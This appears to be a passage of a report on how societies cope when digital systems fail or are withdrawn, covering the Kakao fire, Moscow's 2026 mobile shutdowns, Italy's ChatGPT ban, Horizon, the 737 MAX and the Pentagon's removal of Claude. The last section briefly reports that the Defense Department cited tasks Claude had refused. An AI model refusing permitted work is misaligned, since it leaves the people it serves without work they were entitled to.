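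The outage also locked people out of other companies' services, such as the cryptocurrency exchange Upbit, if they logged in with a Kakao account. Many users probably discovered this dependence only that weekend. It is the kind of embeddedness that Star and Ruhleder describe.

KakaoTalk could send text messages again after about 10 hours. Photos, maps, taxis and payments returned in stages over the next day or so, and email took about four days. According to South Korea's science ministry, it took 127.5 hours, a little over five days, for everything to work again.

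Naver, Kakao's main rival, had servers in the same building but had prepared differently, and most of its affected services were back within 12 hours. Kakao had standby servers elsewhere, but the ministry found that the tools needed to activate them were backed up only inside the Pangyo data centre. The fire therefore disabled both the main servers and the tools for switching to the standby ones.

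People rushed to rival apps. WiseApp, a Korean app analytics firm, estimated that KakaoTalk fell from about 41 million users the day before the fire to 39 million the day after. Over the same period, Line, another messaging app, grew from about 430,000 users to 1.28 million, and Telegram and Facebook Messenger gained about 200,000 each.

The three rivals together gained only about 1.3 million users, or 3% of KakaoTalk's total, even with Line's large increase. Messages were already working again for most of that second day, so the figures may miss people who tried a rival on Saturday night and then went back. A messaging app is also of little use until your friends install it, and persuading them all to switch for a weekend was hardly worth the effort. Arthur modelled this pattern of increasing returns. KakaoTalk remained dominant afterwards.

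Map users could switch much more easily. Naver Map and Tmap, a navigation app, already had plenty of users, and a person could use either without anyone else having to switch. Kakao had over 90% of the market for taxis booked by app, so drivers who relied on it lost most of their bookings on a Saturday evening. But passengers could still use a smaller booking app or hail a taxi in the street, and Korean taxis still had meters. Taxi service therefore continued, though it was worse, and I know of no reliable count of the rides lost.

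In response to the fire, South Korea's parliament voted in December 2022 to extend the disaster planning duties of telephone companies and broadcasters to large online services and data centres. From July 2023, these duties applied to online services with at least 10 million daily users or 2% of the country's internet traffic. The companies also have to spread out or duplicate important equipment.

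These rules make an accidental outage less likely, but backups with the same fault don't help a country that wants to shut down a service on purpose. To do that, Koreans would need alternatives that don't belong to Kakao, such as Naver Map and the taxi meter, which helped them in 2022.

### Galileo's lost week

Galileo, the EU's satellite positioning system, failed for about a week in July 2019, and few people noticed. A receiver needs predictions of each satellite's position and clock reading to calculate its own position. A fault in Galileo's ground equipment stopped the supply of new predictions. The satellites kept transmitting, but the operators warned users from 11 July that the signals might not be good enough to use. They restored the service on 18 July.

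Phones that could use Galileo could generally use GPS too. A receiver needs at least four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock, and GPS alone usually provides more than that. Losing Galileo might make positions a little less accurate, especially between tall buildings, but drivers would still get directions.

The failure caused so little trouble because the phone switched automatically, whereas KakaoTalk's users had to choose another app, install it and hope that their friends did the same. Some receivers can also check satellites against one another and reject one whose signal doesn't fit with the rest, so this kind of fallback can help with malfunctions as well as outages. Drivers on the A9 could have made a similar check only by opening a second map app with independent data.

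Galileo was still in an early phase in 2019, and its designers meant people to use it alongside other systems. The failure therefore shows that Europe could lose one of several satellite systems for a week. It has little bearing on a loss of all satellite positioning, which the estimates of a long outage cover.

### Chatbot outages

Researchers have also used outages to measure how much people rely on AI assistants. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, examined stock trading during ChatGPT outages. If investors use the chatbot to make sense of company news, they should trade less when they can't reach it. Trading volume did fall, and it fell more for companies that had just released news. Price movements were also consistent with less trading by well-informed investors.

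The second result makes the first more convincing, because a general internet problem could reduce trading in every stock but wouldn't obviously reduce it more for companies with fresh news to interpret. The timing of outages isn't completely random, since heavy use can make a service fail. But if that happens mostly at busy times, trading should look higher during outages, so it can't easily explain a fall.

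It's harder to tell from a fall in trading how dependent investors are. Suppose trading drops by 2% during an outage. Perhaps investors responsible for 2% of trades stopped completely, or perhaps those responsible for 20% of trades cut back by a tenth. The market total would be the same, although the first group would be very dependent and the second only slightly. Some investors may also have made the same trade an hour later, in which case the outage did them little harm.

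The study covers only the early period of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used chatbots and the tools could do much less. Reliance has presumably grown since then, but so has the number of good alternatives. When one company's chatbot fails today, some users switch to another, so the outage measures only the loss that remains after they switch. That is the right measure for a government considering withdrawing one provider, but it would underestimate the loss if several assistants failed together.

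### November 2026

Several large systems failed within a week in November 2026, and some people suspected a common cause. CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) quotes stranded travellers who wondered about a cyberattack, and one who didn't necessarily believe the government's explanation. The organisations involved gave separate, fairly ordinary explanations. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) describes the incidents as unrelated.

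Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November and took more than a day to recover fully. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises the company's preliminary report, which traced the failure to a software defect that had gone undetected since July. About 14% of the relevant server capacity was already unavailable for another reason when a routine change sent extra traffic to the rest. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this propagation. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved in the failure.

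Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, went down along with the email. A worker who relied on Copilot to draft messages also lost the ability to send them, so the outage can't show how much anyone depended on the assistant alone.

On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country. Its old communications equipment had become unstable because it was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators identified two sites as possible sources, and a contractor had been installing a router at one of them. The FAA's head said the next day that there was no evidence that AI was involved, though investigators were still looking for the root cause.

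Apple had its own outage on 17 November, which disrupted iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports that Apple blamed an internal update. None of these explanations supports the idea that AI caused the failures, although Microsoft's and the FAA's were preliminary.

The flight stop differs from the other failures because someone ordered it. The FAA chose to halt departures when controllers were getting unreliable information, though some of the system still worked. NDTV Profit reports that the stop lasted from about 3.30 p.m. to 8.15 p.m. Eastern time. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, not all of them because of the stop, and the FAA expected schedules to take until late Sunday to recover. A stop of under five hours led to about two days of disruption, and a minister considering even a brief disconnection would have to take that into account.

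The FAA could act quickly because it already had the authority and a procedure for using it. It could also stop departures safely, since a plane that hasn't left can wait at the gate. A minister who switches off a navigation app has no similarly safe option, because drivers already on the road still have to get where they're going.

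## Working services shut off by order

At about eight in the evening on Thursday 5 March 2026, operators cut off mobile internet in the centre and south of Moscow while drivers were on the road. The state had ordered them to shut off a working network. Parts of the city, which has 13 million people, had no mobile internet for almost three weeks.

### Dates and orders

Accounts of when the outages began differ by four days. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 and the business site Inc. Russia give 3 March, the business daily Kommersant gives 6 March, and RFE/RL's *Moscow's Digital Lockdown* says many of the outages began on 7 March. The best evidence is for 5 March. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) cites a technology site whose sources gave the hour and the districts, and Human Rights Watch (2026) gives the same day. The later dates are easy to explain, because the operators told customers nothing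 until 6 March and the cut then spread. Novaya Gazeta Europe says that by 10 March people were reporting problems in at least 23 districts. The complaints from 3 March may have been about ordinary faults or early tests.

Mobile internet reportedly came back on 24 March, so the shutdown lasted at most 19 days. Some areas got it back sooner. Rzeczpospolita's *Miał być gazowy szczyt w Moskwie. Przybyli przedstawiciele pięciu krajów* puts the length at two to three weeks, depending on the district.

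Two weeks before the cut, President Putin had signed a law that requires operators to suspend service when the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, asks them to. The law also frees them from liability to their customers, RFE/RL reported. Like the FAA, the Russian state already had the authority when it wanted to use it, and the operators had little reason to hesitate.

The Kremlin said the cut was a defence against Ukrainian attacks but gave few details. A ministry source cited by The Moscow Times called it a test of blocking every site not on a government list. The reason for ending it was just as unclear. A lawyer quoted in The Insider's *Internet in central Moscow restored after weeks of shutdowns* thought the FSB had most likely decided the threat was gone, but said nobody knew what the threat had been.

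### What stopped

The map and taxi apps still worked, but the cut removed mobile data, so they often couldn't reach their servers. Home Wi-Fi stayed on, and one woman in central Moscow told The Moscow Times that she could order a taxi from her flat and then spend half an hour walking around looking for it. Other passengers had relatives in connected districts order for them, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *Haos în Moscova din cauza tăierii internetului*. Couriers arrived late or got lost because their navigation apps failed or muddled the route, an accounting expert said in 360.ru's *Такси по телефону и наличные в кошельке*.

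Jamming probably caused some of the navigation trouble. A man who lives on a road used by government motorcades told The Insider that both the phone signal and geolocation disappear when a motorcade passes. Drivers can still navigate with a downloaded map if they lose only mobile data, but without satellite positioning the map can't show them where they are. The reports of lost drivers don't distinguish between these two causes.

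During Moscow's mobile data shutdown, cash machines stopped working, as did card machines that weren't on a landline. One expensive clothes shop near the Kremlin could take only cash for more than a week, even though its tills worked, because they couldn't process cards without data from a loyalty scheme held on outside servers. Some lifts stopped too. Mikhail Klimarev, head of a digital rights group called the Internet Protection Society, told Garvey (2026), in *Moscow’s Mobile Internet Is Back. But for How Long?*, that their emergency call buttons used the mobile network because it was cheaper, and that a lift won't run if its button doesn't work. A minister's advisers probably wouldn't think to check lifts or loyalty cards before cutting mobile data.

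The most serious case in the press reports is medical. For *Internet outages disrupt daily life in Russia*, Chernova and Hodge spoke to a mother near Moscow who follows her diabetic eight-year-old's blood sugar through a continuous data feed and tells him his insulin doses by messaging app. They don't report that the boy came to harm. A home nurse told AFP that she could no longer update her patient list each morning. These cases show that the cut created medical risks, but not how many people got worse care.

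### What kept going

Services with wired connections mostly kept working. Vladimir Ryazansky, whose company manages buildings, said that apartment management systems and street cameras kept running. The online retailer Ozon told Kommersant (*Праздники прошли бессвязно*) that it saw no mass delays at its collection points, most of which have fixed lines. The presidential administration went back to landline telephones.

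Public Wi-Fi should have helped people in the street who had lost mobile internet, but logging in still depended on the mobile network. Users needed a code by text message, and many complained that it never came, according to CNews' *Москвичи массово ищут замену неработающему мобильному интернету. Скупаются стационарные телефоны и пейджеры* (2026).

Taxi services adapted quickly. Yandex Go, Russia's main taxi app, added a button for ordering by phone and paying cash. A manager at one taxi firm told Inc. Russia that calls had risen so sharply that firms had to bring in extra dispatchers. Unlicensed drivers also returned to the streets. So a city whose taxis ran on apps got dispatchers back within a week or two, at least at some firms. But the firms' offices were still online, and dispatching with a working computer is easier than with a radio and a street atlas.

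The taxi firm Maxim gave two accounts of how well this worked. It told Kommersant on about the fifth day that it had seen no significant disruption, but its director later told another newspaper that it was losing 10–30% of its orders during the shutdown. Either the disruption got worse or the first answer was public relations. Some of the customers it lost presumably still made their journeys by phoning a rival or flagging down a car.

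### The list of permitted sites

The Russian government had prepared for shutdowns by listing sites that should stay reachable. The minister for digital development announced the list in August 2025, promising to include everything essential to everyday life, and published a first version in September. The ministry later added shops, banks, food delivery and large taxi services. According to Human Rights Watch, every service on the list keeps its servers in Russia and must by law share information with state agencies.

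On the first day in March, some people in southern Moscow could open only the permitted sites. Elsewhere, even those sites failed. Some places also lost phone signal, which made the list of permitted sites useless to phones there.

A trade association of more than 80 online retailers told Kommersant that a few of the largest services would keep working while all the others stopped. The complaint is about fair competition, but it also matters for anyone who wants to switch off a faulty app, because the services people depend on most have the best claim to an exemption. The Insider names Yandex, whose products include Russia's leading map app, among the companies whose services came back through the list in mid-March. If Yandex's map app had been faulty, the exemption would have kept it running while the shutdown cut off the smaller rivals that drivers might have switched to.

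Limiting people to a few permitted services also leaves them vulnerable if one of those services fails. Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data centre in Vladimir on the night of 11 October 2026 and stopped it completely, and users then complained that they couldn't reach Yandex's taxi and payment services, according to CNews' *В центре Москвы начались проблемы с мобильным интернетом. Они продлятся три дня* (2026).

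### What it cost

Most reports of the damage trace back to two estimates.

| Source | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the IT market, unnamed, speaking to Kommersant | 3–5 billion roubles over the first five days | The digital economy's share of Moscow's output, adjusted for the extent of the cut |
| The Internet Protection Society | 4.8 billion roubles a day for a complete mobile shutdown | The group's own calculator; Klimarev counted 20–25% of the total because the cut was patchy |

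The first estimate works out at 0.6–1 billion roubles a day and the second at about 1–1.2 billion. They agree fairly well, but neither is based on measured takings. Both start with the loss expected from a complete shutdown and reduce it by a guess at how much of the city had lost its connection. The figure of 1 billion roubles a day in many news stories looks like the upper end of the first estimate's total divided by five.

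A billion roubles was about $12 million, or a little under a dollar a day for each resident. That is a large loss for a city, but nowhere near collapse. The figure could be too high, because some purchases may only have been delayed, or too low, because it leaves out the time people spent looking for taxis and a mother's worry about insulin.

The losses were also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Large companies that had been through shutdowns in other regions already had backup connections, a consultant told Kommersant, so small and medium-sized firms suffered most. Couriers, taxis, car-sharing companies and shops with mobile card machines were worst affected. At the food delivery service Chibbis, the share of orders that customers collected themselves fell from the usual 5–6% to 2%. The online retailer Wildberries, by contrast, noticed no drop in orders through its app in Moscow.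 A national estimate of the cost of switching off navigation would have the same problem, because its modest average would combine many people who hardly notice with some who lose most of a month's income.

### Paper maps

Wildberries sold 170% more road maps in Moscow on 6–10 March than on the same days in February, as well as 70% more folding maps and 20% more maps of Moscow, according to RIA Novosti's *Москвичи стали массово скупать пейджеры, рации и бумажные карты* (2026). The bookshop chain Chitai-Gorod reported that sales of atlases and guidebooks rose 48% over a week.

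These figures became the most repeated fact about the shutdown, but they support less than the headlines suggested because Wildberries did not say how many copies it sold. If it normally sold 100 road maps in five days, the increase would bring that to 270, in a city where people take about 1.7 million taxi rides on a weekday. The rise does seem to be a response to the cut and not just the start of spring, because people bought more of the maps they could use in a car, while sales of world maps were flat or slightly down and sales of wall maps of Moscow rose by only 1%.

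Pager sales rose 73%, although Russia's last paging network closed in 2021. Wildberries said the pagers were for contacting customers and staff, so many were probably the kind cafés use to tell customers their food is ready.

Sales of Wi-Fi routers on Wildberries didn't change. The company thought Russians had already stocked up in 2025, when router sales rose by 70% in value. Mobile shutdowns had been common in the regions since that spring, and one monitoring project had counted more than 11,900 by the end of the year. In Nizhny Novgorod, the authorities had restricted mobile internet since May 2025. The Insider describes a village in the Kaluga region where the woman at the Ozon collection point could no longer scan codes, so she called someone on a basic phone and read out the tiny numbers on each parcel.

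The regions may be better evidence than Moscow on whether people can live without mobile navigation for a long time. Some places had managed without it for more than six months, much longer than any of the accidental outages. But they had fixed lines throughout, and far fewer reporters recording problems.

### Did people get used to it?

The restrictions in Moscow came back twice more in forms that are easy to compare.

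| | March 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 19 days | 5 days | 3 days, starting in the morning |
| Area | Centre and south, then at least 23 districts | Parts of Moscow and its region | Inside the Third Ring Road |
| Warning | None; operators wrote to customers the next day | The day before | The day before |

In May, as the authorities prepared for the Victory Day parade, some taxi drivers moved to the outskirts, where they had a connection, or picked up passengers in the street. This was sensible for the drivers but didn't much help people in the centre who needed a taxi.

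St Petersburg had internet restrictions on 34 of the 82 days from 1 March to 21 May, by a local newspaper's count. In June its governor announced that tourist offices and street guides were giving visitors paper maps, according to Meduza's *В Петербурге — на фоне отключений интернета — туристам стали выдавать бумажные карты* (2026). The maps were a backstop for tourists, although some headlines presented them as advice to give up on apps. The other measures he described were a telephone helpline, free city Wi-Fi and a request to put the city's tourism site on the permitted list. When the local newspaper tested the Wi-Fi in December and March, it found no network at many of the marked points and a slow one at others, so the paper maps were probably the most dependable of these measures. Sales of road atlases were up 55% on the year before, according to the publisher quoted in Charter 97's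 *В Петербурге начнут раздавать бумажные карты на фоне отключений интернета* (2026), so interest had continued after the first panic.

Before the October restrictions, which were imposed during two summits, the ministry announced the area and the hours and said that voice calls, Wi-Fi and exempt sites would keep working (Meduza, *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29*, 2026). By then the list had more than 500 services. The scooter firm Whoosh had introduced a way to ride without a mobile connection, and a leading theatre asked its audience to print their tickets. A telecoms analyst said in Kommersant's *Центр вышел из сети* that some taxi drivers and couriers still forgot to carry cash or download maps. A driver who stayed at home that day judged from the colours in his app that fares near the Kremlin were 1.5 to 2 times the usual level, but the police had closed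 many of the roads there, which would have raised fares anyway.

Users measured mobile speeds 17 to 18 times lower than normal in October. Even the lowest readings, 10–12 megabits a second, would be plenty for a map, so whether someone could navigate depended on their app being on the list.

Vedomosti's *Как прошли три дня ограничений мобильного интернета* (2026) described customers and businesses as adapting, and the scooters and backup lines show that some had. It's much harder to tell how much this reduced the disruption, because the October cut was also shorter, smaller and better announced than the one in March, so it would have been easier to cope with even if nobody had adapted. Separating the two effects would require counts of rides and deliveries in both months, compared with how many people had lost their connection.

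Klimarev told Garvey that some people changed their habits, but others moved away and some businesses closed. A survey of the firms still operating in October would find them well adapted, partly because it would leave out those that had closed.

### How far Moscow resembles a faulty app

The Russian state could ignore objections that would stop most elected governments. Authorities in at least 40 cities refused permission for protests against the shutdowns, giving reasons that included snow and tree inspections, and police in Moscow detained at least 14 people at a peaceful protest. We therefore can't tell from Moscow whether a minister who had to win a vote or survive a court case would have kept the cut going for 19 days. But the economic damage alone didn't force the government to stop. Businesses still had some influence, because their complaints about the list were much more likely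 to get an answer than the protesters' complaints about the shutdown.

The cut was also far wider than the withdrawal of one app, because it took away maps, payments and messages together. Normally, a driver without a map could ring the passenger, and a passenger without a taxi app could pay a street taxi by card. Turning off only the map would presumably cost much less than a billion roubles a day. But losing the map service itself would be worse in one way, because during the cut Muscovites could still look up a route at home before leaving.

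The services that Muscovites lost were working properly. Switching off a map that sends lorries down narrow lanes reduces jams and accidents, but Muscovites saw no benefit from their shutdown and were given only an assurance about drones. That probably made them keener to find ways round the shutdown than they would have been if they had known the app was dangerous.

### Hiding the traffic in a war

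Google's removal of live traffic data in Ukraine was a very narrow shutdown, and it may not have been ordered at all, since Google said only that it had consulted the authorities there. The reason was that live traffic data can reveal troop movements. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, saw a traffic jam on Google Maps on a Russian road leading to the Ukrainian border. The data probably came from the phones of civilians held up by Russian army columns, and the invasion began soon afterwards. The same display could reveal Ukrainian troops or show where refugees were gathering.

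Google confirmed on 27 February, three days into the invasion, that it had hidden the traffic layer and the display of how busy places were. It hasn't published a timeline for that decision or for a similar one that the Israeli military requested in October 2023. With a working switch, the change itself is very unlikely to take more than a day, since Trimble removed more than this in an afternoon.

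Because Google only hid the traffic data and kept using it to choose routes, almost nobody lost anything they needed for a journey. There was no need for exemptions, and people had little reason to work around the shutoff. But if the data had been wrong, as Trimble's was, hiding it would have left drivers following bad directions and less likely to notice.

### Italy without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT was working as usual, and the dispute was about how OpenAI handled data. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy within about a day. It reopened the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal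 data.

The authority had no control over OpenAI's servers, but a legal order to the company was enough. This makes the case a much closer match than Moscow for the withdrawal of a single provider in a democracy. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, publicly called the order disproportionate, but the authority is independent of the government and kept to its conditions.

People in Italy had ways around the block from the start. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was still available, and within days an Italian developer had put up a substitute called PizzaGPT. People could also use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

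In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky analyzed the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere to cancel out anything that affected all the countries alike. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

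To measure the use of tools that get round blocks, the study used daily figures for Google searches and for Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. It compared Italy with an artificial "Italy", a weighted mix of other countries whose figures had followed the same path before the ban. Use of the tools rose significantly in the real Italy. The study's explanation is that programmers quickly found a way round the block, but that looking for one disrupted their work for two days.

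A fall of half is suspiciously large. ChatGPT was four months old, and if 30% of these programmers had been using it for work, output could have halved only if all of them stopped working and many of the others slowed down. Two working days is also a short period in which to tell an effect from chance, and because they fell in the week before Easter, Italians may have started their holidays on different days from everyone else.

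Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version of the work, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the first result look less certain. It uses daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better work for a short time after the ban, perhaps because they had been losing time to bad suggestions. Experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The effect was therefore more mixed than a halving of Italian programmers' output, and even the first version found that the drop lasted only days.

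Programmers rely on assistants far more now than they did in spring 2023, when most of those who used ChatGPT copied a question into a web page and copied code back. Today's assistants work inside the programmer's tools, where they edit many files and run the tests themselves. A team that lost them might have to maintain code that none of its members had written. Many more companies now sell assistants, so losing one provider for a month might still do a country fairly little harm. An order that covered all of them would disrupt programmers' work much more than Italy's order did.

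## Attempts to withdraw systems judged faulty or unacceptable

Organisations have tried to withdraw accounting software, an airliner, welfare algorithms and AI models because something was wrong with them, as the minister with the bad navigation app would be doing. Moscow's mobile networks and Italy's ChatGPT, by contrast, were working normally when officials stopped them. Each attempt to withdraw a faulty system has two delays, the first from when someone in charge knew of the problem to the decision to withdraw the system, and the second from that decision to the day the system was gone. Dependence on the system can lengthen both delays, and so can denial of the problem.

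### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu runs, in its branches in 1999. Bugs in Horizon made it look as though money was missing. The Post Office made the self-employed subpostmasters who run most branches repay these apparent losses, and prosecuted many of them. Courts wrongly convicted nearly 1,000 people, and a further 10,000 can claim compensation, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*.

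The same magazine had published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. The Post Office defended Horizon for another ten years, until the High Court ruled in 2019 that it contained "bugs, errors and defects", as The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* recounts. Around 2021 the Post Office announced it would build its own replacement, New Branch IT. It abandoned that plan in 2025 because the cost and complexity had grown too much, and began looking for outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

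Meanwhile the Post Office needed Horizon, and The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reports that it kept Fujitsu on for another year, to March 2027. In May 2026 the Post Office chose the consultancy Accenture to take over running Horizon, for £322.8 million, and a retail software firm, OneView Commerce, to supply new tills for £169.2 million. By the end of June it had put off signing the OneView contract three times.

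The Post Office's chief technology officer expects Fujitsu to leave 8 to 12 months after both contracts are signed, and Horizon to be gone by 2030. The 2030 date comes from a Computer Weekly interview, relayed by the Arabic news site شبكة الطيف الإخبارية in *تم طرد فوجيتسو أخيرًا من مكتب البريد في صفقات استبدال Horizon*. The tender for Accenture's contract allowed for extensions to 2033, so removal could take longer. Even if Horizon is gone by 2030, it will have lasted 21 years after the first press reports about its victims.

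Dependence can't explain the first ten of those years, because the Post Office insisted that its accounts were right and so wasn't looking for another accounting system. It had an extra reason to insist, since admitting the bugs would have cast doubt on its prosecutions.

After 2019, dependence is a much better explanation. Branches record their sales and cash in Horizon, so switching it off without a replacement would close the counters. They kept their accounts on paper before 1999, but going back would mean retraining staff at thousands of branches and finding another way to handle all the services that now go through the till. A government spokesperson quoted by The London Economic blamed past under-investment, which "can't be rectified overnight". That's true, but the Post Office had already had a long time to address it. The failed in-house project also shows that paying for a fallback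 doesn't guarantee getting one.

The wrongful prosecutions, the worst of the harm from Horizon, ended around 2015, but later versions of the software stayed in use. Horizon produced false shortfalls, but people chose to treat them as proof of a crime, and they could stop doing that without changing the software. This suggests an option missing from the minister's list, which is to keep a faulty system running but stop trusting its output. That suits an accounting system, whose figures someone can check before acting on them, but it suits a navigation app less well, since having to check every turn would remove most of the app's advantage over an atlas.

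Waiting was also expensive. According to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*, the Post Office has paid victims some £1.5 billion so far. That is about three times the combined value of the two new contracts. Much of that money is for harm done before 2021, so replacing Horizon that year would not have prevented it. Replacing it in 2009 would have prevented some of the harm, but only if the Post Office had also admitted why a replacement was needed.

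### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of a fast withdrawal. Its control program, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the EU on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. About 387 aircraft stopped flying, and the FAA didn't let them back into service until November 2020.

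The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, much faster than the Post Office acted, but four and a half months after the first. About five weeks after the first crash, Lion Air's, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have some 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, according to the US House transport committee's final report of September 2020. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

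The FAA made the same choice as the minister in the earlier example, who waits for a repair. Its estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades of flying and thousands of aircraft that Boeing hadn't yet built, so it implied a very small chance of a crash in any one month. The FAA could believe the estimate and still think the repair would arrive in time. The second crash killed 157 people before the repair arrived. Two crashes in five months, from a fleet of a few hundred, strongly suggest that the estimate was too low, although a crash can happen even when a low estimate of the risk is correct.

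Once the regulators had decided, airlines withdrew the MAX within hours because they had other planes. The MAX made up one or two per cent of the world's airliners. Airlines kept older aircraft in service longer and cancelled some flights, which cost them and Boeing a lot of money but stranded few people for long. Boeing had also sold the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, so crews could return immediately to the older 737. In the switch-off condition, $F$ was close to $V$ for nearly everyone except Boeing.

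If every Boeing and Airbus had carried the same faulty program, airlines would have had no other planes to fall back on. Regulators might still have grounded them all, since air travel can stop for a while without leaving people short of food, but they would presumably have wanted more than three days to decide.

### Algorithms that governments cancelled

Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand and colleagues compiled the largest collection of withdrawals in *Automating Public Services*, a 2022 report from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab and the charity Carnegie UK. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. These included systems that flagged possible benefit fraud, scored families for risk of child abuse or predicted crime. In about half the cases, one reason was that the agency itself doubted whether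 the system worked. Protests, press investigations and court cases were also common reasons, and many cases involved more than one of these reasons.

A system is easier to withdraw when its effectiveness is in doubt. If a fraud detector mostly flags people who haven't committed fraud, $V$ is small and the agency gives up little by dropping it. It is harder to withdraw a system that works well for most people but badly harms a few, and a count of cancellations doesn't measure how often governments manage to do this.

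When officials withdrew a system, they often returned to what they had been doing before. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. The model lowered about 39% of them. Pupils protested, including outside the Department for Education, and the government dropped the model four days after results day. Pupils then got their teachers' grade wherever it was higher than the model's. The regulator could make this change over a weekend because it had already collected the teachers' grades as an input to the model.

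Australia's "robodebt" scheme lasted for years even though it had a fallback. It averaged people's annual income over the fortnights of the year and demanded repayment of benefits if the average didn't match what they had reported. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could easily appear to owe money. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging had no proper legal basis. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose in court, and later repaid hundreds of thousands of people.

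Officials had checked people's payslips before robodebt and could have gone back to doing so at any time, though this would have required more staff and recovered less money. The government was dependent in a sense, but on the savings the scheme was supposed to bring in, much of which was money people didn't owe.

*The Fall of an Algorithm*, a 2024 conference paper by Nari Johnson and colleagues, examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of its harms. It divides the process of abandonment into six phases: discovery of the harm, diagnosis of the cause, dissemination to the public, dialogue with whoever runs the system, the decision, and the "death" of the algorithm. Campaigns can return to an earlier phase. The paper also finds that features of the technology and of the organisation around it can help or hinder abandonment.

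Dependence on a system should matter most in the last two phases. Robodebt remained in the earlier phases for years while the people who ran it disputed that anything was wrong. The withdrawal of Horizon stalled twice, first during a dispute over whether the system had bugs and then during its removal.

### Claude and the Pentagon

The best recent test of the second delay is the US Defense Department's removal of Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Staff used it to write software and to search and summarise intelligence, partly through Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform run by the data firm Palantir.

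Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to a chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out on 27 February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the department had to start removing its main AI model just as it began using that model in a war.

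The department objected mainly to what Anthropic wouldn't allow, and only secondarily to how Claude performed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the department cited tasks the model had refused, though Anthropic later resolved these. Hegseth's label, "supply chain risk", had been meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. In September, an appeals court upheld one such designation by two votes to one (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)), a month after a California judge found a parallel one unlawful. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the two sides were still arguing over a rehearing in mid-November.

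This litigation cast little doubt on the removal itself. Even the ruling against the government left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The courts disagreed about how far the government could go in punishing the company.

A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's AI technology. They were to start with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence (Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026)). The department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, but only for national security work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Like the list of permitted sites in Moscow, the exemption favours keeping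 a system where people depend on it most.

Users resisted, mostly by delaying. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to prolong the phase-out, hoping the two sides would settle. Other staff complied and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

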